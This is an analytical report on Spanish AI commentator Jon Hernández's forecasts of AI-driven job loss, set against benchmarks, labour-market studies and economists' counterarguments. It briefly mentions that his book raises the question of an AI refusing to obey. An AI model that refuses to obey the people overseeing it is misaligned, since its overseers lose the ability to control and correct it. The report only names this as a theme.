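# Jon Hernández's warnings about AI and job loss in Spain and elsewhere

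## Who Jon Hernández is and why he talks about work

Jon Hernández warns that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon be able to do any job that people do at a computer, and that people who cannot use it will lose their place in the labour market. In an interview that looked ahead to 2026, he said AI would reach that ability in about a year. He also said in a podcast that workers in Spain had two years to become fluent in AI, as Genbeta's *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026) reported on 9 November 2026.

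Hernández is a Spanish *divulgador*, someone who explains a technical subject to the general public. He came to AI from photography, and his publisher mentions no background in research or economics. The publisher says he likes to call himself a normal person who saw early that AI would change society. His audience reaches well beyond Spain, and much of the press coverage of his forecasts comes from Argentina.

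### From photography to AI

*Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo por no usar* (Morales, 2026) describes how Hernández moved from photography to AI, drawing on an interview that the Argentine news site Infobae published on 27 October. He was working as a photographer in 2023 when he came across a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably kill them. The article called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI models and was not about employment. Hernández started reading about AI, opened a YouTube channel the same year and sold all his cameras around 2024.

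"It was not a voluntary change," he told Morales. But he had expected to use AI to take work from other photographers, and he did not see himself as running away from a threat.

That remark already contains much of his later message about jobs. It implies that the danger to a worker is a competitor in the same trade who adopts the tool first, and that the sensible response is to adopt it before they do. Morales treats this idea, that AI is an advantage to seize before everyone else does, as the theme of the whole conversation.

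His own career only partly fits the remark, since he left photography and began explaining AI. A photographer who uses AI can win clients from other photographers as long as clients still want to pay a photographer. When Hernández says that AI will do the whole job, he is describing a different situation, where working faster than one's colleagues may not help much.

### Automation, augmentation, displacement and agents

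A photography studio is a convenient place to separate four terms that discussions of AI and work tend to run together.

Automation is a machine doing a task in place of a person. For example, a photography studio uses software to remove the background from 500 catalogue pictures, which an assistant used to do by hand. Augmentation is a person using a machine to do a task faster or better. The studio's photographer still chooses and retouches the wedding portraits, but an AI editing tool shortens the work from two days to an afternoon. Displacement means people losing jobs, or not being hired, because a machine does the work. The studio lets the assistant go, or doesn't replace her when she leaves.

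An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself. If the photographer asks it to deliver the photos from Saturday's wedding, it opens the folder, discards the blurred frames, corrects the colours in the rest, uploads a gallery and writes to the couple.

Automation does not always displace workers, because the photographer's assistant may find other things to do in the studio once software cuts out the backgrounds. Augmentation can displace workers if, for example, the photographer now handles twice as many weddings in a town that has no more of them than before, since the extra ones come from a colleague. Hernández had this case in mind for himself. His warning concerns computer-based work, whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, so that someone could do it remotely. It does not extend to taking the photographs in the church.

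Hernández is at least as keen to talk about AI helping workers as he is to warn about it replacing them. In *El futuro no será de quien más sepa de inteligencia artificial*, an interview published by the Basque research centre Tecnalia on 29 September 2026, he said that AI mainly helps people do more things, faster. He gave the example of someone deciding whether a piece of software or an investment is worth the money, who can ask AI to read dozens of sources, compare the options and write a report. That work used to take hours, days or a whole team. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that he told listeners of the podcast Roca Project to stop using ChatGPT as if it were Google, because it sometimes invents things. He also disliked the popular comparison with an intern who takes orders, preferring to think of it as a co-worker, and said he gets the most value from it by testing his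 own ideas.

The example of the report also shows that AI can augment one person's work while displacing other people. If one person with AI does in an hour what a team did in a week, the team may have nothing left to do. When Tecnalia asked Hernández what would continue to depend on human judgment alone, he said he would not name many such abilities "for ever", because AI keeps crossing each red line that people draw.

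He told Morales that his biggest surprise in three years came in December 2025, when models began to use tools and, in his view, true agents first appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released early agents before then, so December is probably when agents became good enough to change his own habits. In January and February 2026 he built agents with OpenClaw, a program for running them, and stopped using ChatGPT and Claude. He went back when those platforms added the same abilities. He says another leap came in mid-2026 with the applications Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work.

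### His audience and his business

Hernández's YouTube channel has more than 800,000 subscribers. Hadad (2026) reports in *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*, an interview for Infobae's La Fórmula Podcast, that Hernández gives talks, advises companies on adopting new technology, hosts a podcast and directs a master's degree in AI at BIG school, an online business school. He also teaches courses and has written a book.

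Hernández also interviews people who disagree with him on his podcast. A list of sources by Cotec (2026), a Spanish innovation foundation, includes his 3 April 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ramon López de Mántaras, who insisted that AI is software and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what it does. López de Mántaras proposed "advanced information processors" instead.

Hernández's warning and his income are most closely connected in the master's degree, which is aimed largely at people whose jobs he says are at risk. BIG school, which began in 2018 with marketing courses, now counts more than 30,000 students in over 50 countries. Its *Plan de estudios Máster de inteligencia artificial* (2025) lists Hernández as director and as the teacher of the introductions to large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and to agents. He also teaches the modules on ChatGPT (22 lessons),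 Claude (11), Gemini (9) and ChatGPT's agents (10). The school addresses the degree first to people in "any cognitive work", such as marketing, design, programming or data analysis, and then to recent graduates looking for a specialism that employers want. It tells them what they will be able to do "in only 3 months".

Hernández earns his living by teaching the skill he calls indispensable, so he has a motive to make the deadline sound near. That motive is a good reason to check his dates against other evidence, but it neither refutes nor supports his forecasts.

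Hernández has more commercial interest in some of his claims than in others. His claim that AI fluency, which he defines as using AI tools with ease in one's own work, will keep a person employable helps a school attract students. His claim that AI will do any computer-based job is awkward for a school if taken literally, because employers wouldn't need people fluent in AI for work that AI does alone. But alarm also attracts viewers on YouTube, where Hernández has a channel.

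Editorial Planeta published Hernández's first book, *La hostIA que viene*, on 27 May 2026. The title means roughly "the blow that is coming" and is a pun. *Hostia* is the communion wafer and also slang for a hard blow, and the capitals spell IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. In its press sheet, Planeta summarises the book's argument that AI is already replacing jobs, pushing productivity to new heights and leaving millions of people outside the system, so that adapting to it, once an advantage, is now an obligation. Planeta also says the world will be unrecognisable within a few years, with great benefits as well as reasons to worry. This summary is promotional, and it gives no country or precise figure for the "millions of people".

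Work is only one theme of the book. *'La hostIA que viene', obsolescencia programada y nanomáquinas en la sangre*, an episode on Spanish public radio (RTVE) of 23 August 2026, introduced it as a study of the labour market, creativity, education and daily life. Morales picks out another question from the book, which is what will happen on the day an AI refuses to obey.

### His wider fears and hopes

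That question is closer to Yudkowsky's article than to employment, and it is one of the worries Hernández has had since he started. "We are creating a technology that we do not understand," he told Hadad in the interview of 13 November 2026. The complaint has a basis, because engineers train a model on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can test what the model does but often cannot trace why.

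He also believes that AI is moving faster than the rules meant to govern it, and that the results include dangers for cybersecurity. Hadad asked him why prominent people in the field had recently begun to voice distrust of it. Hernández replied that the story was old and had only now gone viral. He said his channel was already reporting in 2023 on scientists who thought the work was going too fast and could lead to problems.

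His hopes are just as large. El Destape's *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026) quoted him on 4 November as saying, "In ten years we cure all diseases." He immediately qualified this, saying he did not know whether medicine would prevent diseases from developing, but that it would at least cure or treat them. Treating diseases is a much lower bar than curing them, and doctors already treat many illnesses they cannot cure. To make the forecast sound less wild, he said that doctors a century ago lobotomised people they took to be mentally ill, and that today's treatments may look equally barbaric in ten years. The comparison shows that medicine can change beyond recognition, but it gives no reason to expect a century's worth of change in a decade.

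He bases that on the idea that progress in AI is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and that people are bad at dealing with such growth. His forecasts about work rest on the same premise. But AI's effects also depend on slower processes, so he could be right about the speed of AI and still be wrong about the date of a cure or a dismissal. A new drug has to go through trials in patients, which commonly take years, and an office has to decide to change how it works. Hernández accepts the point about offices and allows for it in his two-year period for Spain.

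### How far to trust the record

The sources for his views are interviews, podcasts, press reports and the book, and most of them record speech. People talking on a podcast round their numbers and leave out conditions they would put in writing, and a reporter who cuts two hours of talk to 400 words drops more of those conditions. Interviews printed as questions and answers, such as Tecnalia's, are closest to what he said. Articles that relay another outlet's interview are less accurate, and headlines are the least accurate, even when they contain quotation marks.

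Genbeta's headline has Hernández saying that within two years fluent handling of AI "will determine who keeps a job". In the article, he says more bluntly that in two years anyone "not fluent in artificial intelligence will be out of the labour market". Unlike his statement, the headline leaves room for degrees of skill and for luck. It also omits that he was talking about Spain and thought it might happen sooner elsewhere.

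El Destape's headline attributes to Hernández himself the prediction that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred. In the text, he attributes it to "very important scientists" and then agrees that it is not so extravagant. In a smaller error, the description of another episode about the book, RTVE's *'La hostIA que viene', amigos de lo ajeno y un cinemista*, calls the author Jon Fernández.

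The most important rewording of his warning about work is in an El Cronista report on his interview with the Spanish newspaper *20 minutos*. Its web address reads, in Spanish, "in one year AI will be able to replace any job". In the text, Hernández says that AI cannot yet do anyone's job but that in about a year it will be able to replace "any remote job" at the same quality as a human. Another quotation in the report uses the phrase "any job with a computer". The wording in the web address covers jobs such as plumbing, which the other two exclude.

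## Which jobs he says AI can take, and by when

Hernández's one-year forecast is very strong because it covers "any" remote job, from scripted call-centre work to tax advice, novel writing and engineering done from home. If even one of those jobs still needed a person after a year, the forecast as he worded it would be wrong.

The year runs from his interview with *20 minutos*, which El Cronista relayed without giving its date. El Cronista also quotes Hernández as saying that AI would be able to replace "any job with a computer" in 2026, which suggests he gave the interview during 2025. If so, the deadline falls within 2026 and has either passed or is about to.

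### What the forecast covers

Both statements are about what AI can do. An employer who could replace a translator with AI may keep her anyway, because clients like her or because nobody has looked into replacing her. Elsewhere in the interview, Hernández talks about jobs being lost, saying that in less than a year "we could see" jobs that people now do from home disappear. He also says that companies want efficiency and lower costs, so the transition will be inevitable if AI does the work faster and without mistakes.

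Taken literally, his forecasts mean that some jobs will disappear slightly before AI can do every remote job. This is possible if the easiest jobs go first. But employers would also have to act almost as soon as the technology works, and in November 2026 he was telling Spanish workers that employers are slow. His forecast of what AI will be able to do could therefore come true on time while most of the jobs still exist.

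"Any remote job" and "any job with a computer" also differ. A dentist's receptionist spends most of her day at a computer, but she can't work from home because she also greets patients and notices when one of them looks faint. A subtitler can work from home. "Any remote job" is the fairer claim to test because it covers only computer-based work, which doesn't require AI to have a body.

### The occupations he names

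He expected jobs in customer service, technical support, content writing and administration to disappear first because, he said, AI could already do repetitive tasks, answer queries, write texts and analyse data at least as accurately as people.

Hernández said AI could already do all that, but also that it could not yet do anyone's job. Both can be true because a job includes more than its typical task. A support technician answers queries, but she also notices that 40 customers this week have the same fault and persuades the engineers to fix it. AI that answers every query perfectly has automated most of her day but still can't replace her. Hernández forecast that AI would learn the rest of the job within a year, and accuracy on single tasks is weak evidence for that.

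He expected the first wave of job losses to hit interns, because companies give them simple tasks, which are the easiest to automate. But tasks that are simple for an intern are not always simple for AI. In 2025, AI agents regularly handed in files that wouldn't open, which interns rarely do. A better reason to think interns are exposed is that someone senior already checks their work, so a company can give the same tasks to AI and catch its mistakes in the same way.

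In an October 2026 interview with Morales, Hernández said that young people who had studied programming on their elders' advice were right to be angry. He spoke as if the harm had already happened, but gave no date for it. Programming suits AI agents unusually well because an agent can run the code it has written and revise it if it fails, whereas it has no such check when drafting a letter to an angry customer.

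In the same conversation he said "nobody is safe", referring to age rather than occupation. He argued that a 45-year-old should not look away, since AI will affect even people of 60.

In a caption to Hadad's interview of 13 November 2026, Infobae paraphrases Hernández as saying that work based on repetitive tasks has its days numbered. That is a much smaller change than AI that can do any remote job, because plenty of remote work, such as negotiating a contract or planning a research project, is not repetitive.

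El Cronista's list doesn't name law or medicine, but "any remote job" would cover some work in both. A lawyer drafting contracts at home and a radiologist reading scans from another city do computer-based work, unlike a surgeon or a GP pressing on a patient's stomach. Hernández's hopes for medicine concern cures and give little indication of whether doctors will keep their jobs.

### Creative work

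Hernández has variously described AI as a replacement for creative workers, as unable to match them yet, and as a help to them. He told *20 minutos* that content writing was among the jobs that could disappear within a year. In the same interview he advised people to concentrate on skills that AI "still cannot replicate", naming creativity, empathy and solving complex problems.

Separating routine copy from original work can reconcile the two statements. A shop that needs 300 product descriptions wants them correct and readable and won't pay extra for a distinctive voice, as a publisher buying a novel would. His old trade divides similarly, between catalogue pictures and portraits commissioned from a particular photographer. But he did not make this distinction in the interview, and a lot of creative income comes from routine work.

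His list of safe skills is harder to reconcile with his forecast. Many remote jobs consist largely of solving complex problems. If AI can do any of these jobs at human quality in about a year, it will also be able to solve complex problems by then, and someone who retrains in that skill on his advice might finish the course just as the advantage runs out.

By September 2026, when he spoke to Tecnalia about AI crossing every red line, he had largely given up such lists. He called this one of the hardest things to digest. He did not strictly contradict his earlier interview, because the word "still" had left room for change. But workers could have used that interview to look for safer jobs, and his later remarks suggest that any such job would be safe only temporarily.

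He was also more optimistic about creativity in the Tecnalia interview. He said AI was helping people come up with ideas and business models because they had an intelligence beside them that widened what they could attempt, not because "we are all suddenly geniuses".

### His exceptions

El Cronista gives childcare as an example of work that AI might never do as a person does, or that many people would not trust it to do. Hernández's own words support only the second claim. He said he would think twice before leaving his children with a robot nanny, which is about trust, since he might hesitate even if the robot were safer than the average babysitter.

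His forecast covered only remote work, so it did not include childcare. But trust could protect some remote jobs. Some patients who see a therapist by video, for example, will want a human even if AI gives equally good advice. Trust also changes with experience and price. A parent who would refuse a robot nanny today may reconsider if the neighbours have used one for three years without trouble.

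His other exception comes from his two-year forecast about AI fluency. Genbeta paraphrases him as saying that people who cannot use AI will struggle to find work, except in jobs that do not pass through a computer. He was describing who will need to know AI, not whose work AI can do. A language model can explain how to replace a boiler valve but cannot replace it, so plumbers are also protected from AI doing their work for as long as robots remain clumsy or expensive. However, a plumber who never uses AI at work may still lose customers to one who uses it to answer enquiries at midnight.

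### Testing the forecast on office tasks

Two tests from autumn 2025 come close to measuring what Hernández predicted. Both compared AI's work with work that professionals had already done, but their results differed.

The first test is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations that consist mostly of knowledge work, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They include customer service representatives, software developers, editors, lawyers and nurses, so the test covers much of Hernández's list and some jobs he left out. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. A typical task takes a person about seven hours.

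To grade a model, other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with the human's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

One of the tasks is for an auditor. The model receives a spreadsheet of figures on financial-crime risk for two quarters of 2024. It has to work out how many rows an auditor should check, calculate how much each figure changed between the quarters, and mark the rows to examine. The instructions set a confidence level of 90% and a tolerable error rate of 10%. The standard formula for the sample size is

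n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.645, the value for 90% confidence, and e is the 10% error rate, or 0.1. The share of faulty rows, p, is unknown, so an auditor sets it at 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The result is 67.7, rounded up to 68 rows, before any adjustment for the size of the spreadsheet.

Applying the formula is easy, but choosing the rows is harder because the sample has to include figures that moved by more than 20% and certain parts of the bank that had problems in the past. A model that gets the formula right but leaves out one of those parts produces a bad sample, and an experienced auditor will probably notice.

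When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This rise in about six months strongly supports Hernández's belief that AI's abilities are growing very quickly, and it came well before his deadline.

But each task is one part of a job that someone has already selected and described. The auditor's instructions list the units with past problems. At work she would have to know about them or learn of them from a colleague, and defend her sample when the bank's managers objected. The models in the test only have to submit one piece of work. At a score of 83%, graders still preferred the human's work in about one comparison in six.

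### Testing it on freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a test of larger pieces of work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including an interactive dashboard of data on world happiness, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and plans for a house made from a shipping container. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, and half took more than 11.5 hours. The average project cost a little over $600.

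An AI agent gets the client's brief and the same files as the freelancer. Evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work passes.

The best agent in the first round, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects (six out of 240). Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, later reached 3.75% (nine). These results date from around the time of Hernández's forecast and show how few of the projects AI could complete then. Models have improved a great deal since, so the results don't describe AI in December 2026.

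In the early failures, some agents delivered corrupted files or a few seconds of video when the client had asked for several minutes. In other failed projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did best on sound effects, logos, advertising images, written reports and simple data displays. Several of those are creative work, which fits Hernández's warning to content writers better than his assurance about creativity.

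The gap between 47.6% and 2.5%, in tests published about a month apart, comes largely from the kind of work tested. Both tests cover remote work, but GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many of the freelance projects involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings, and an agent has to keep a long piece of work consistent from start to finish. Depending on which test they looked at, someone in autumn 2025 could have thought that AI was about halfway to Hernández's forecast or that it had barely started.

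The weaker result matters more because he said "any remote job". By spring 2026 he was close to right about office tasks clearly described in advance. High scores on GDPval don't show that he was right about whole jobs, because AI would also have to do well on long projects and on work with incomplete instructions, in every remote occupation.

### Whether AI needs to be intelligent to take a job

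Cotec reports that Ramon López de Mántaras, an emeritus professor at Spain's national research council, made a more basic objection on Hernández's podcast in April 2025 by rejecting the word "intelligence".

Whether AI deserves the word "intelligent" has little bearing by itself on job loss, because employers pay for a correct invoice or a working program and will not much care how intelligent its producer is. López de Mántaras (2024), in *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?*, describes AI as software that solves complex problems which require intelligence when people solve them, a definition that doesn't require the software itself to be intelligent. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This work used to take laboratories months or years, and AlphaFold can do it whether or not it understands what a protein is.

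López de Mántaras (2026) has a stronger argument that does bear on jobs. In the abstract of a January 2026 lecture, he says that AI systems lack basic knowledge about the world and that this limits their understanding of it and of language. He argues that understanding the world requires interacting with it through a body. If he is right, AI should make mistakes that no competent worker would make, even in remote work, and an employer would need a person to catch them.

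He would expect mistakes like the house that changed shape between drawings, since anyone who has walked around a building knows that its windows stay where they are. But if such mistakes came from the lack of a body, better software should not remove them, and the rise in GDPval scores shows that models without bodies can improve very quickly at professional work. His argument is more convincing for jobs that Hernández already exempts, such as plumbing, than for accountancy.

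### How other forecasters have done

More cautious forecasters have recently underestimated AI, which is a reason to hesitate before dismissing as exaggeration a forecast that AI will do any remote job in a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

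Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but he also underestimated it. He had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it passed that in July.

Neither measure shows whether AI can replace workers. A mathematics problem has a clear question and a checkable answer, which most jobs lack. A company's revenue grows whether its customers use AI to help their staff or to replace them. Todd also found that one group, the leaders of AI companies, had expected slightly too much. Hernández's one-year forecast is closer to their predictions than to those of the experts who were too cautious.

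## How he expects jobs to be lost, and how many

Hernández believes that many office workers in Spain still have jobs only because their employers don't know what AI can do. "If your boss knew what I know, he would already have replaced you," he said on Uri Sabat's podcast *La fórmula del éxito*, in remarks that Genbeta reported on 9 November 2026.

In Hernández's account, AI first becomes able to do a job, which he had expected to happen within about a year. The employee keeps her job for a while because her employer doesn't notice, or notices and does nothing. He estimated that this adoption lag, the time between AI being able to do a task and employers using it for that task, would last two years in Spain, and said it might be shorter elsewhere. After that, he said, anyone who is not fluent in AI will be out of the labour market.

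Two years from November 2026 is late 2028, so nobody can check the forecast yet. Genbeta calls it a personal forecast and mentions no data behind it.

The last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If a boss could replace an invoicing clerk with AI, he could replace her just as easily after she had taken a course in it. Knowing how to use AI would protect her job only if the firm still needed someone to give the AI its invoices and check the results. A department of ten might need two such people, and the other eight would lose their jobs even if all ten knew how to use AI.

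### Why employers are slow

Hernández told Sabat that firms hold back because of cost, company culture or a boss who is "a dinosaur". He compared them with companies that still don't use Excel, which Microsoft released in 1985, and with couriers who ask for a signature on a paper delivery note instead of a handheld device. These examples point to a much longer delay than two years.

Figures on Spanish firms are consistent with either a short delay or a long one. The national statistics institute, INE, found that about 21% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in early 2025, up from about 12% a year earlier. The share would pass half in 2027, well before Hernández's deadline, if it kept growing by the same proportion each year, but not until 2029 if it rose by the same nine percentage points each year. The share of firms that could replace staff with AI is smaller, because a firm that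 uses it to write Instagram captions counts as a user.

His list leaves out the time it takes to reorganise work. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Even if an AI could read insurance claims perfectly, a well-informed boss at an insurer would still need time to connect it to the files, decide who answers for a wrongful refusal and change what happens to a claim after the AI has read it.

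Spanish law also makes it expensive to dismiss people. An employer who dismisses someone for economic or technical reasons owes 20 days' pay per year of service, or 33 days if a court finds the dismissal unfair, up to a limit in each case. Employers owe no such compensation when they choose not to replace someone who leaves. AI may therefore reduce hiring in Spain before it leads to dismissals, which would hurt graduates before it hurt the 45-year-old whom Hernández tells not to look away.

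### Firms that ignore AI

In an interview on 27 October 2026, Hernández warned employees against hiding AI from their bosses. He told Morales that a worker is more likely to lose her job because her boss is an AI "denier" than because her boss favours AI. He said layoffs will be concentrated in companies that failed to apply AI.

Hernández treats a boss who ignores AI as a danger to employees in that interview, but as a piece of luck for them in the one with Sabat. Both can be true at different times. Suppose two firms in the same town file tax returns for small businesses. One adopts AI and halves its prices. The other doesn't, and its staff keep their jobs for a year because nobody there has thought of replacing them, but then its clients leave and it closes.

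In this example all the layoffs happen at the firm that ignored AI, as Hernández says they will. But AI still caused them, and the town ends up with fewer tax-filing jobs unless lower prices bring in many new clients. His claim is about which firms will cut jobs, and it could be right whether the total is small or large.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum tested a similar claim in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, then compared junior and senior employment at adopters and other firms before and after the technology spread.

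From early 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell relative to the other firms, by around 8% after six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. This was mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors; they did not dismiss more of them. The result is compatible with what Hernández told Morales about people who already have jobs, but graduates looking for a first job had worse prospects at the adopters than at the other firms.

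AI may not explain the whole gap. Firms that advertise for AI specialists tend to be large and technical, and many such firms overhired in 2021 and 2022. The gap also opened within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is very soon for a new tool to have changed how many people a company needs. Hernández's claim also depends on whether firms that ignore AI eventually fail, which a study of so few years could not show.

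### The printing press and the regions

Hernández told Morales that nobody can opt out of AI, and compared it to the printing press. He said the cities that adopted the press first grew 60% faster than the others, but every city adopted it in the end. A person can move first and gain an advantage, he said, or move later, "dragged along by the tide".

The figure comes from the economist Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Dittmar compared population growth between 1500 and 1600 in European cities that had printing presses by 1500 with growth in similar cities that had none. If a city without a press grew by 30% over the century, one with a press would have grown by about 48%.

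Dittmar did not measure what happened to workers. A city could grow quickly while its scribes lost their living, because printers, merchants and students were moving in. Some of these newcomers would have come from places without a press. The effect also took a century to build up, so it is a poor guide to the next two years. The study does support the more modest claim that places can gain from adopting an information technology early.

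According to the subheading of Morales's article, Hernández sees Latin America as more awake to AI than Europe. Spain doesn't fit that comparison well. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that about 42% of working-age people in Spain used AI in the second half of 2025, the sixth-highest share in the world. No Latin American country was in the top ten. But Hernández may have been talking about attitudes, and people can use a chatbot at home without being alert to what it may do to their jobs.

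Even if Latin Americans are more alert, their jobs may not be safer. Spanish companies send many customer calls to centres in countries such as Colombia and Peru. A telephone company in Madrid that replaces its agents with AI might end a contract in Lima first, because that is easier than dismissing its own staff. This would fit his remark that the change could come sooner outside Spain, though the reason would be unrelated to how quickly people in Lima learn to use AI.

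### Young workers

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI concerns the group Hernández expected to suffer first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records up to July 2025 for millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how many of the tasks involved AI could do, then tracked employment in each occupation by age group.

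Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak.

The 13% is a relative decline. If a firm's young staff in unexposed jobs grew from 100 to 110, its young staff in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 96. The comparison is between workers at the same firm, so a bad year for the whole company can't explain the difference. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers' employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

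Critics have offered other explanations, including the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a firm removes much of the effect of these factors, but a company short of money may well stop hiring young programmers before young receptionists, whatever AI can do. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

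In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found even less effect in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had made almost no difference to either, even for people who used them often. This is compatible with the American result, because a survey of people who have jobs misses graduates whom nobody hired. But it does count against the idea that AI had already transformed work for everyone else. All these data predate the much better agents of 2026.

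In Spain the signs are weaker. El Plural's *Javier Cañizares, CEO de Hirint* (2026) cites the report *Emergentes 2026*, which found that job offers for juniors in computing and telecommunications fell by 5% between April 2025 and March 2026. The fall is small, and offers for experienced staff may have fallen too. Still, this is the sector where one would expect AI to hurt juniors first.

Some large employers have kept hiring. Mateos (2025) reported in the business newspaper *Expansión* in December that the consultancy EY takes on about 1,000 interns a year in Spain and gives 85% of them a permanent place. José Luis Risco, a partner there, said the firm still wanted the same kind of junior but that their daily work had changed. Hernández argued that interns are exposed because companies give them simple tasks. So far, EY has automated those tasks and given its interns different ones.

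### Layoffs and unemployment so far

If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, the United States would be a likely place to see it, because employers there can dismiss staff easily and most of the leading AI companies are American. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put US unemployment at 4.4% in December 2025, which is low by the standards of recent decades.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the layoffs that American companies blame on AI. It recorded about 55,000 in 2025, or fewer than 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, since a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. It could also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies chose not to fill because of AI.

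In Spain, unemployment fell to 9.9% at the end of 2025, the first time since 2008 that INE had recorded a rate below 10%. That is still more than twice the American rate, for reasons that long predate ChatGPT. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (2023), a paper by Albanesi, Dias da Silva, Jimeno and colleagues published by the Banco de España, also found no sign of AI destroying jobs. In 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment, especially those with many young and skilled workers. But the AI of those years recognised images and recommended products. It could not write a report, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of the systems that worry Hernández.

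Hernández says employers' slowness to adopt AI is hiding what it can already do, so low unemployment doesn't refute his account. This makes the account hard to test before late 2028, because if jobs don't vanish, he can say employers are still catching up. A fairer test is to look at firms that have already caught up, where junior hiring has fallen but mass dismissals have been rare.

### How many jobs he expects to go

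Hernández puts dates on his forecasts, but he does not seem to have said how many people will lose their jobs or how high unemployment will go. The press sheet for his book mentions millions of people outside the system, but that is his publisher's phrase, not his forecast.

Taken literally, the two-year forecast implies a figure for job losses. INE counted about 22.5 million people in work and 2.5 million unemployed at the end of 2025. If only a quarter of those in work do computer-based jobs, and half of that quarter are not fluent in AI by late 2028, 2.8 million people would lose their jobs. If they all kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from about 10% to about 21%. Spain's record is about 27%, reached in early 2013 after five years of economic crisis.

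He may have meant only that such people will struggle to get hired, as in Genbeta's milder paraphrase. In that case most of the 2.8 million would keep their jobs until they resigned or their firm got into trouble, and unemployment would rise much more slowly. A listener therefore can't tell whether he is predicting a difficult job market or a depression.

He does not seem to have taken a position on universal basic income either, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. ElHuffPost's *Venden el veneno y el antídoto* (2026) reported in June that AI company leaders who predict the end of jobs, among them Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, now support such an income. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches ethics at Simon Fraser University in Canada, told the site that these leaders see it as a defensive measure and a form of compensation.

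The question matters for Hernández's argument. Training might help people who lose their jobs because they can't use AI. But if AI does any remote job as well as a person, training won't help most people who lose their jobs, and they will need an income from somewhere else.

### The case that AI will create more jobs

Many economists expect AI to create at least as much work as it removes. Toni Roldán, who directs the economic policy centre at the Spanish business school Esade, told Onda Cero in September 2026 that mass job destruction was unlikely because every technological revolution has created many jobs (*Toni Roldán señala los primeros efectos que la IA está teniendo*). The headline quotes him as saying that American companies were hiring more than ever.

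Accountants are a common example. In *La gran paradoja de la IA es que creará más empleo*, Andrés (2026) recalls that the spreadsheet did in seconds what had taken an employee a day. Departments that calculated by hand disappeared in the 1980s, but the accountants moved into other roles. Once a forecast costs almost nothing, a company that used to order one a year may want one every week, and somebody has to decide what to put in it.

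Farming shows how jobs can also appear in other industries. In a podcast that the Kellogg School of Management (2026) described in August, the economist Benjamin Jones pointed out that one combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day. Food became cheap, farmers' average income rose, and workers left farming, "not without some pain", as other parts of the economy grew.

Andrés also reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that automation in the United States would remove work equal to 36 million jobs by 2035. That number converts saved hours into jobs and does not mean 36 million dismissals. Workers would offset about 25 million of those jobs by spending the saved time on other tasks within the same occupation. The remaining 11 million, about 6.5% of the labour force, would have to retrain and change occupation. McKinsey concludes that there will be enough jobs,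 and that the problem of the next decade is moving people between them.

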